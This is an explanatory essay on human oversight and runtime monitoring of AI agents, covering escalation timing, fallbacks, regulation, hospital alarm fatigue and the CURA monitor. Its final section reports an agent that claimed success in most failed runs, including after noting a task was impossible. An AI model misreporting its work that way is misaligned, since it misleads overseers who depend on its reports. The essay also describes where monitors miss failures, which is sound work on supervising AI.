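Escalation has five stages: the monitor detects the deviation, a notification reaches the supervisor, and the supervisor answers, works out what is wrong, and acts. Together, these stages have to take less time than is left before harm occurs. In the invented example below, a feeding robot's spoon has gone off course and will hit the user's cheek in 6 seconds.

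| Stage | Caregiver in the next room | User with a stop button | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Notification | 2 s | 0.2 s | – |
| Answer | 15 s | 1 s | – |
| Understanding | 8 s | 1.5 s | – |
| Action | 2 s | 1 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **28 s** | **4.7 s** | **1.3 s** |

The caregiver is 22 seconds too late. The user has barely enough time, but someone with a motor impairment may need longer to reach the button. Only the automatic pause leaves a comfortable margin.

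A builder should plan for slow answers as well as typical ones. If the caregiver usually answers in 15 seconds but takes two minutes one time in ten, the fallback action has to keep the user safe for at least two minutes. Speeding up detection can also slow the human response, because a more sensitive threshold produces more false alarms, and people tend to respond more slowly to a system that is often wrong.

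How long a person has to respond depends on the harm. A caregiver who can easily respond in time to help with a robot stalled over the bowl may still be too late to protect the user's cheek. A wrong insulin dose may leave minutes to intervene, but a sleeping user may need longer than that to wake up and answer.

RESCUE's horizons are based on the response beginning immediately. If a person needed the equivalent of 20 steps to respond, an alarm for a run with a horizon at step 44 would have to come by step 24, unless the robot could safely wait.

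### What the agent does while it waits

A good fallback action makes the wait for a person safe. If the feeding robot stops with the spoon in mid-air, it can stay that way for an hour without hurting anyone. Stopping works when the harm depends on the agent's next movement, but not when the agent was preventing harm or when the danger continues after it stops.

| Situation | Risk of simply stopping | Possible fallback |
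|---|---|---|
| Spoon in mid-air | Food gets cold | Hold still, then retract |
| Spoon in the user's mouth | The user cannot close their mouth or turn away | Hold loosely, then withdraw slowly once the mouth opens |
| Robot lifting a person out of bed | The person stays suspended, or falls if the grip releases | Keep supporting their weight and lower them onto the bed |
| Pump giving a drug the patient needs | The patient goes without the drug | Continue at a dose approved in advance |
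| Software agent halfway through moving records | Some records are missing or duplicated | Finish or undo the current batch, then wait |

A single fallback is rarely enough for a whole task. For example, RESCUE's scripted recovery includes releasing whatever the gripper holds, which is reasonable if it is holding a block but dangerous if it is holding a person.

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) describe similar problems in finance in *MI9*, a framework for supervising software agents. Shutting down a trading agent mid-transaction can leave the bank exposed to price changes it meant to insure against. Blocking an agent that monitors risk can leave a whole trading desk without supervision. They also warn that an abrupt shutdown can corrupt the agent's stored state, which makes a safe restart harder.

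The builder can test fallbacks by triggering an alarm on purpose at every stage of the task, first with a dummy in place of the user. The builder can also check what happens when the fallback itself fails, for example if the arm cannot retract because the user has bitten the spoon.

### When nobody answers

A system fails closed if it blocks an action when approval is missing or the monitor has stopped working. It fails open if it lets the action go ahead. The builder has to choose between these for each action, because using one setting for the whole agent can be dangerous.

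Permanently deleting a file should fail closed, since the file can still be deleted later. Insulin delivery needs both settings. An unusually large dose could wait for confirmation, but the background supply should continue if the monitor crashes or the user is asleep. For the feeding robot, failing closed between spoonfuls is safer, although a user who lives alone might miss dinner because the internet connection dropped.

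Wang and colleagues use both approaches. In one of their example rules, a manager must approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. If no approval arrives in that time, the monitor can record a violation and pass the case to the part of the system that chooses a response. Another rule fails closed, because an agent cannot move to a goal that would place it in a higher risk category unless the move is authorised.

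When records of the agent's actions arrive late or out of order, however, the paper favors missing a violation over halting legitimate work. It argues that a mistaken halt often costs a company more than an occasional undetected violation. That may be true of office work, but tolerating missed violations is a poor default for a robot near someone's face. The paper also claims that late records can never cause a false alarm, which is hard to reconcile with the 60-second rule, since a delayed record of a real approval would look the same as no approval.

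The system also needs a plan for an unanswered call. For example, the feeding robot might hold still for 10 seconds, retract, and call the caregiver. If the caregiver didn't answer within a minute, it could call a second person, and after five minutes it could end the meal and stay parked until someone released it. These times are invented. If the alarm concerned the user's breathing, parking the arm would not help, so the robot should immediately call everyone nearby.

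### Graded responses

The feeding robot has separate thresholds for warning, pausing and stopping. Similarly, Wang and colleagues define four levels of containment for software agents. The table breaks these levels into smaller steps and gives a possible equivalent for the feeding robot.

| Response | Feeding robot | Software agent in MI9 |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records an unusual force and carries on | Keeps working while the monitor collects more detail |
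| Warn | Turns on a light | Keeps working while a person receives a notification |
| Ask | Waits for a click before approaching the mouth | Waits for a person at high-risk decisions |
| Pause | Finishes the spoonful but starts no new one | Finishes its current task but makes no new plans until someone reviews it |
| Restrict | Moves slowly and stays away from the face | Loses some tools, or gets read-only versions |
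| Stop | Retracts and ends the meal | Works in isolation, where its tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect |

If these measures fail to contain a critical violation, the last resort is to shut the agent down. A severe alarm must be able to skip the milder steps. For example, letting a feeding robot finish the current spoonful is dangerous if the spoon is heading for the user's eye.

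The response to a violation can also depend on which agent commits it. Wang and colleagues rate each agent from 0 to 3 on 12 capabilities, which cover how independently it works, how far it adapts and how much it remembers. They divide the total by the maximum of 36 to get a score between 0 and 1. Agents with higher scores get closer monitoring and stricter containment.

The score measures capability more than danger. A feeding robot with fixed goals and no memory between meals would score close to zero, even though it puts a utensil in someone's mouth. The framework allows organisations to add other factors, such as the effect on their business, and a builder of home robots would have to add physical harm.

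The evidence for MI9 is limited. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, and a language model also judged the results. MI9 detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only 58% of the attempts as they happened. The test did not measure whether graded containment caused less disruption than a shutdown, which is the main argument for using graded containment.

### What the supervisor needs to see

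A caregiver who receives only the words "anomaly detected" has to work out the problem from scratch, which lengthens the understanding stage. A more useful message would give:

- what the agent was doing, and what it has done since the alarm
- which rule or score set off the alarm, and by how much
- how long the current state will stay safe
- what the supervisor can do now, and what each choice will cause

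The feeding robot's supervisor might see a live picture with a short note that the camera lost sight of the mouth, the spoon has stopped 4 centimetres from the left cheek, and the arm can hold there safely. Buttons could let them retract the arm, resume feeding or speak to the user.

A risk score given without a range can mislead a supervisor. *Article 14 at runtime*, an opinion post on a European Commission forum that promotes an open-source oversight tool, gives the example of a risk of 0.4. With a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.45, the estimate is fairly precise, but with a range of 0.15 to 0.85 it is very uncertain, and the supervisor may want to look at the robot before deciding. A caregiver would probably find "the camera can't see clearly" more helpful than either range.

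The supervisor's decision also has to bind the agent, an arrangement that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls an effective gate. A builder can check this by having the agent propose a harmless action, rejecting it, and seeing whether the agent takes it anyway.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act includes duties of human oversight for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the design requirements. The provider, usually the manufacturer, must make it possible for supervisors to:

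- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state"

The last requirement is relevant to fallback actions, because a stop button that cuts off a needed drug would not leave the patient in a safe state. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The article does not specify a false-alarm rate or how quickly someone must answer. It sets a minimum number of supervisors only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

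Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think normal use may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately.

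A family may fall outside these duties, because the definition of a deployer quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* excludes personal, non-professional use. A care company that supervises a man's feeding robot would be a deployer, but his daughter would not be if she did the same job.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Both dates appear in the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page and in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. EY, a consultancy, includes medical devices and machinery among the Annex I products, so the later date would apply to an insulin controller that counts as high-risk.

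The amendments also affect which products the duties cover. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. On that wording, a manufacturer could not avoid the definition by selling a feeding robot as a convenience. A monitor might also qualify, because the definition includes components intended to prevent risks to health. But the Commission may limit the oversight requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify how, so manufacturers don't yet know exactly which requirements will apply to them.

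Australia has more detailed criteria for agents, but only for government bodies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published them in June as an addition to its technical standard for AI. The agency describes the document as best-practice guidance, but expects those bodies to apply it when they use agents. The document words some criteria as "must" and others as "should".

| Subject | Agencies must | Agencies should |
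|---|---|---|
| People | Assign a person accountability for the agent's decisions and maintain human oversight | Provide escalation procedures and human review at decision points |
| Failure | Build in fail-safes and set minimum requirements for kill switches | Provide fallbacks when a software tool fails or takes too long |
| Monitoring | Monitor agents continuously | Set up a central "control tower" to oversee all of them |

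The *Whole of AI lifecycle* page from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) allows two forms of oversight. A person can be "in the loop", taking part in decisions, or "on the loop", watching and intervening when needed. Agencies must also enable people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, and document how a case reaches a person. The DTA's *Design* page suggests automatic rollback as a fail-safe, which suits an agent that edits records better than one whose physical actions can't be undone. The DTA's *Monitor* page lists actions outside an agent's permitted scope and gradual changes in its goals among the things to watch for.

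The Australian criteria on timeouts cover software tools that don't respond, but not supervisors who don't answer. Articles 14 and 26 don't cover unresponsive supervisors either, so the agency or manufacturer has to decide how long an agent may wait and what it does after that.

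## Why are so many alarms false, and what does that do to the people who answer them?

When deviations are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a deviation, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of the 990 sound runs), so its precision is about 15%. If only 1 run in 1,000 contains a deviation, precision falls to 1.8%, and the supervisor answers about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

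The base rate, which is the share of runs that contain a deviation, depends on the agent, not the monitor. A software update that makes a feeding robot ten times more reliable therefore also makes each alarm almost nine times less likely to be correct, so the caregiver may stop trusting the monitor just as the robot improves.

| Monitor | Precision with 10 deviations in 1,000 runs | Precision with 1 deviation in 1,000 runs |
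|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 5% false-alarm rate | 15% | 1.8% |
| 100% recall, 5% false-alarm rate | 17% | 2.0% |
| 90% recall, 2.5% false-alarm rate | 27% | 3.5% |
| 90% recall, 0.5% false-alarm rate | 65% | 15% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision far more than raising recall does. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of a deviation multiplied by recall and divided by the false-alarm rate, here 1/99 × 0.90/0.05, or about 0.18 to 1. Perfect recall would improve these odds by only a ninth, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would double them. Higher recall still matters for safety, because the one deviation in ten that the monitor misses could injure someone. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall too, so the right balance depends on how serious each kind of error is.

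### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the best records of this problem. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

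Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, using the recorded heart signals and, when needed, blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. When pairs of the scientists rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

| Alarm | What should trigger it | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for about 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
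| Ventricular fibrillation | A fluttering signal with no distinct beats | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more beats in a row from the lower chambers, at 100 a minute or faster | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more such beats at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more such beats at 50 a minute or slower | 1,260 | 97% |

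One patient produced 45% of these alarms, because the patient's heartbeats gave only a weak signal in most of the electrode readings. Even if all 5,725 of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too, so this patient alone doesn't account for the high rate of false alarms.

The researchers rated the signal as poor in only 9% of false alarms, so poor signals were not the main cause. Some false alarms came from ordinary movement. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can look like a dangerous rhythm in six of the seven available views of the heart's electrical activity, while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. Others came from the monitors' settings, because staff had switched on the special pacemaker mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

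The nurse scientists judged only the alarms that sounded, so their figures give the monitors' precision but not how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### Where "80% to 99% false" comes from

Many articles repeat that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false, a figure that also counts true alarms that need no response. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85% to 99% of alarms require no clinical intervention, according to ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013). MDedge, a medical news site, says 80% to 99% are false "and/or" need no intervention. By 2021, *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* put the share that are simply "false" at 86% to 99.5%.

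Counting unimportant alarms as false overstates the false-alarm rate. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) summarises a 1994 study of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Staff classed 68% as false and another 26% as caused by their own handling of the patient. The combined 94% could be called unimportant, but not false. Only 5% of the alarms led to a change in treatment.

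In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's condition, and a valid alarm actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In a children's intensive care unit, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care were the most extreme case, with 95% valid and 1% actionable.

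The share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36% across the studies reviewed in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016). Most hospital alarms therefore call for no action, but there is no single figure for how many are false.

A better sensor cannot remove alarms that are accurate but require no action. One of Drew and colleagues' patients had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135. The default limit was 130, so the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A feeding robot could have the same problem if a rule forbids any tilt of the spoon. If an empty spoon tipped on its way back to the bowl, the alarm would be correct and would count towards the monitor's precision, but the caregiver would have nothing to do.

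Some alarms remain in use after the reason for them is gone. Extra heartbeats called premature ventricular contractions set off 854,901 of the San Francisco alarms. When hospitals began monitoring hearts in the late 1960s, nurses gave drugs to suppress these beats. A trial published in 1989 found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo, and doctors stopped treating the beats, but monitors still report them. The San Francisco hospital had set these alarms to make no sound.

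Many alarms concern the equipment instead of the patient. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 86% were technical, meaning the monitor could not get a reading, for example because an electrode had come loose. In the two busier departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average. The researchers could not determine how many of the other alarms were false.

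### Slower answers

In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators attributed this to alarm fatigue, in which people exposed to many alarms stop noticing them or respond more slowly. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites a federal database with more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years. That category is broader than alarm fatigue, so the total doesn't show how many deaths fatigue caused.

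Bonafide and colleagues looked for the effect directly by filming 36 nurses for 210 hours with cameras in patients' rooms. They timed how long each nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, then grouped them by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

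| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The typical response became much slower in intensive care but not on the ward. The slowest responses on the ward did become far slower, and a fallback action has to cover those.

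The results are consistent with alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The researchers did not adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off many alarms may also be busier. A nurse who has just checked the patient may have good reason to think the next alarm is harmless. The highest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. A later study by Bonafide's group, covered in Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), linked response times to how long the nurse had been working, how ill the patient was, staffing levels and fatigue.

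The number of alarms may matter more than whether they are false. Paine and colleagues describe a study of adult surgical patients in which nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to those with the fewest. The study found no link between response time and exposure to false alarms. If the number does matter more, correct but trivial alarms about a feeding robot could wear a caregiver down as much as false ones.

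Staff in the Swedish departments confirmed the most severe alarms, which they could silence only at the bedside, in a median of 11 seconds, compared with 132 seconds for less severe ones. The researchers estimated that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Staff thus seem able to keep responding quickly to a distinct group of urgent alarms when the total number rises, although pressing a confirmation button does not show that anyone assessed the patient.

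Interviews with 20 staff members revealed another cause of delay. The departments had assigned nobody to watch the central screens, and most interviewees thought the whole team shared responsibility. One physician said that colleagues might not react because they assumed the alarm was someone else's problem. A care home with several robots could avoid this by naming one person to answer each alarm and another as backup.

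People may also match their response rate to how often they think an alarm is right. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena report a finding that nurses who believe 10% of alarms are true respond to about 10% of them. As a rough model, if 15% of alarms are correct, as with the monitor at the start of this section, a supervisor would answer a random 15% of them. The monitor correctly flags 9 of the 10 deviations, so the supervisor would deal with only 1.4 on average. Perfect recall would raise that number to 1.7. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 5.8, because 65% of alarms would then be correct and the supervisor would answer 65% of them.

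Real supervisors do better than this model when they have clues about which alarms are serious. The nurses in Bonafide and colleagues' study had few such clues, because the text message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. A caregiver who goes to the feeding robot when the alarm sounds is complying with the monitor, and one who stays in the kitchen because no alarm has sounded is relying on it.

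In the simplest account, false alarms weaken compliance and misses weaken reliance. Someone who has walked to the robot 50 times for nothing will walk more slowly the next time. If they find that the monitor missed a collision, they will start checking the robot even when there is no alarm, and lose the time the monitor was meant to save.

The monitor described at the start of this section gives the caregiver good reason to rely on its silence but weaker reason to comply with its alarms. The chance of a deviation is 15% after an alarm but only about 0.1% after a silent run, since the monitor misses 1 deviation and stays silent for about 940 sound runs. The caregiver often sees false alarms, but a miss happens only once in 1,000 runs, and the caregiver may learn of it only when someone is hurt.

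Experiments have given conflicting results about how separate the two effects are. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a simulated drone with imperfect alarms, and their results supported the simple account. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley then challenged it in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). In their experiment, 32 students carried out a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that tended to miss failures appeared to reduce only reliance, while one that tended to raise false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

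One possible explanation is that a false alarm is an obvious mistake, which makes people doubt everything the system does, including when it raises no alarm. But the students faced many failures in a short session where nobody could get hurt. The result gives builders a reason to take false alarms seriously, but it does not show that they are worse than misses when a miss can injure someone.

### Too much trust and too little attention

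People can also trust automation too much, which researchers call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, these participants missed it more often than people working without the aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

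A user of an insulin controller could make the same mistakes by ignoring symptoms because no alarm has sounded, or by confirming a dangerous dose because the controller suggested it. Similarly, a supervisor who has approved 99 harmless requests from a software agent may approve the hundredth without reading it. The agent's written explanation could help the supervisor notice a mistake or make the mistake look reasonable.

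Watching the agent continuously is not a dependable alternative. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour. People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A caregiver looking for one bad spoonful in 1,000 would be looking for something ten times rarer still.

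A monitor with very few false alarms may create a different problem, because a caregiver who gets only one call a month may not remember how to release the arm. Practice alarms could keep the skill fresh, as long as the caregiver learns immediately afterwards that each was a drill and doesn't count it as another false alarm.

### What the remedies do to misses

Any change that suppresses alarms can also suppress correct ones. Paine and colleagues found eight studies of ways to reduce hospital alarms. Most tested several changes at once, so it is unclear which change had an effect. Only some of the eight measured what happened to patients.

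The safest alarms to remove are those that nobody would act on even if they were true. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, so the San Francisco hospital turned those alarms into silent text messages, which Drew and colleagues expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Another hospital instead moved the same alarm to the highest level of urgency so that nurses would look at it. Paine and colleagues report that this hospital's alarm rate fell without an increase in adverse events, but the hospital had also changed other settings.

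Widening the permitted range removes alarms near the boundary, including correct ones. In a randomised trial that Paine and colleagues describe, lowering the blood-oxygen limit from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients with the lower limit had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen.

A delay, like the persistence window described earlier, lets an alarm sound only if the problem lasts. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted 10 seconds or more, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms. It would have kept the alarms for all 12 episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, all of which were life-threatening. A 30-second delay would also have kept those 12, but staff would have been alerted to each cardiac arrest half a minute late.

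Where most alarms are brief, a long delay before sounding them would eliminate many. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Their shortness suggests that many were unimportant, but a brief drop in oxygen can be real. If a robot's spoon will hit the user's cheek in six seconds, even a 10-second delay would make a correct alarm come too late.

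A system can also combine repeated alarms into one notification. Fernandes, Miles and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for Coping with Alarm Fatigue in Hospital Environments*, limited caregivers to one notification of each type per patient within a set period. This cut notifications by up to 99.3%, from 586 to 4. They tested the method on recordings from 32 operations, with no staff responding, so the result doesn't show whether staff would have missed a patient who got worse between notifications.

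Requiring two monitors to agree can sharply reduce false alarms. Suppose two independent monitors each have 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If an alarm requires both, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% and precision rises from 15% to 77%, but recall falls to 81%. If either monitor can raise an alarm alone, recall rises to 99% and precision falls to 9%.

Real signals are rarely independent. In one of Drew and colleagues' examples, the movement that looked like a dangerous heart rhythm also disturbed the breathing signal, which showed 162 breaths a minute. The blood pressure and oxygen signals still showed a normal pulse, so they were better second checks than breathing.

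Combining signals can also help a monitor recognise that nothing is wrong. In 91% of the false asystole alarms, at least one view of the heart showed a heartbeat. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors use every view and count smaller beats. But the American standard excludes very small waves because the upper chambers of the heart can still produce them when the lower chambers stop, and a monitor that counted these waves as heartbeats would miss the emergency.

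Setting alarm limits for the individual patient can reduce both false alarms and missed changes. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a patient with an irregular rhythm and a resting heart rate of 130–140. With the default limits of 50 and 130, the monitor would sound constantly but would not alert staff when treatment brought the rate down. Limits of 100 and 150 would remove many of the unnecessary alarms and alert staff when the rate had fallen.

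Nurses rarely achieved this. Fidler and colleagues found in the same San Francisco records that staff adjusted the heart-rate limits for only 51% of the patients who had heart-rate alarms, after a median of 17.9 hours. The median change was 5 beats a minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower, and the alarm rate did not fall. One nurse lowered a patient's limit from 50 to 48, and the monitor raised 41 more alarms in the next 2.6 hours because the patient's heart rate kept dipping just below 48.

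Fidler and colleagues also suggest monitoring trends. A fall in heart rate from 51 to 49 beats a minute crosses the default limit but probably doesn't matter, while a sudden fall from 90 to 51 may be serious but doesn't cross it.

Personal limits are also risky if they treat a patient's current state as healthy. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, had nurses in a Chinese recovery unit set limits 20–30% above and below each patient's average. If a patient's heart rate averaged 135, a 20% margin would let it reach 162 without an alarm. The unit reported fewer alarm-related adverse outcomes afterwards, but it had also introduced short alarm delays, training and many other measures. Because the researchers only compared results before and after all these changes, they could not tell how much the new limits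 contributed.

The builder of a feeding robot can test a proposed change to its monitor on recorded runs by counting the deviations that the monitor would no longer report or would report too late. The recordings should include some meals during which the monitor raised no alarm.

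## How well does monitoring work on software agents?

Kumar and colleagues found that the easiest check for failure, reading a software agent's own report at the end of a run, was close to useless. They ran a capable agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents use ordinary desktop programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71. It claimed success in 64 of the failed runs. Six others ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the last one. The agent never reported that it had failed.

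The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. Its instructions may partly explain this, because they reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to second-guess an earlier check on whether the task was possible. That check wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to the check and claimed success.

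The claims of success also became less reliable as runs got longer. Those made within the first ten steps were right 88% of the time, compared with 41% for those made after fifty steps.

A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was wrong in 118 of its 214 claims of success on the same tasks. Kumar and colleagues count another 142 runs in which the agent declared failure, and take this as a sign that more capable agents are less willing to report trouble. That count looks doubtful because the 214 claims of success and the 147 runs that reached the 100-step limit already add up to all 361 runs. Most of the "declared" failures were probably runs that ran out of steps.

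### Signs that a run is going wrong

Kumar and colleagues' monitor, CURA, ignores the final report and uses four kinds of evidence from the run itself.

| Evidence | What the monitor measures |
|---|---|
| Effort | How much text the agent generates and how many steps it takes |
| Wording | How often its reasoning matches one of 16 fixed patterns, such as "different approach" or "going in circles", and whether it then repeats a recent action anyway |
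| Departure from successful behaviour | How unusual a step's duration, text output, reasoning length and effect on the screen are for that type of action |
| Unexpected screens | How far the next screenshot is from a prediction learned from successful runs |

An agent's wording is informative about whether a run failed, but far from conclusive. Phrases that signal a change of plan appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long on average, which gave the agent more chances to use such phrases.

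The monitor measures six such signals at every step the agent takes, expresses each in standard deviations from its normal value and adds them up. It then keeps a running total of these step scores using CUSUM, which subtracts a fixed allowance at each step, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold set by Learn-then-Test. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold was about 17. If the step scores in a failing run average 1.5 and the allowance is 0.5, the total grows by 1 a step and the alarm comes at about step 17. The monitor will usually miss a run that goes wrong and ends within a dozen steps.

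| Limit on false alarms | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the 10% limit, the monitor caught 30 of the 71 failures (42%) and interrupted 19 of the 290 successful runs (6.6%), so about 61% of its alarms were correct. These figures come from the same successful runs that set the threshold. On runs held back for testing, the monitor caught 41% of failures and interrupted 5.6% of successful runs.

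The lead time runs from the alarm to the end of the task. A typical call to the model took about 7 seconds and the agent made roughly 1.3 calls per step, so 31 steps would last between four and five minutes. That would give someone nearby time to check on the agent. But the agent may already have done harm before the alarm, such as overwriting the wrong file, and the lead time doesn't show how often that happened.

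### What CURA misses

Counting how much text the agent generated separated failed runs from successful ones afterwards almost as well as CURA's combined score did. The AUROC was 80% for the text count and 83% for CURA, and with 71 failures the gap could easily be chance. CURA did better during the run at the 10% and 20% limits. In the held-out test, it caught 41% of failures at the 10% limit, while an alarm based only on the amount of text caught 34%. At the 20% limit the figures were 56% and 38%, but at 5% the text alarm was slightly ahead. The 7-point difference at the 10% limit is about five failed runs, so a builder with little time could reasonably start with the text count.

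Recall varied widely between programs. At the 10% limit, the monitor caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught 22% of failures in the browser and none of the five failures in the word processor and media player. Most of the missed runs were short and tidy, and ended with the agent confidently and falsely claiming success.

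In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan without trouble, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about the style the user wanted. The agent would have scored 0.29 out of 1, compared with 0.99 when it was given the right content. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs, so a monitor would have to check the plan itself to catch such a mistake.

The threshold also stopped working when the researchers replaced the model that wrote the agent's plans with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5. The false-alarm rate tripled. A company that changes models every few months would have to record new calibration runs each time.

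A supervisor can learn little from a CURA alarm about what is wrong. Kumar and colleagues tried to use CURA's signals to separate failures that a better plan would fix from those it would not, and did barely better than chance. They also had a language model judge from a single screenshot whether the run had departed from expectations. Its AUROC was 49.7%, where 50% is chance.

These results concern agents that are not trying to avoid detection.

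### Handing the run to a stronger model

Kumar and colleagues then tested whether responding to the alarm could make failed tasks succeed. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the threshold for a 20% limit on false alarms. The "overseer" was another AI model, again Claude Opus 5, and no person took part. When the alarm went off, the overseer read the task, the plan, the latest steps and the screenshot, then gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again, at most twice per run. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

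For comparison, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 write the plan from the start for every failed task. This recovered 23 tasks, as many as waiting for an alarm did, and 17 of them were the same. Waiting for an alarm used the stronger model in only about half of the runs.

The figure of 23 probably overstates what the overseer achieved, because an agent that repeats a task sometimes succeeds without help. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 13 outcome changes in each group could come from this variation alone. They did not test interventions at random moments, which would have shown how much the alarm's timing mattered.

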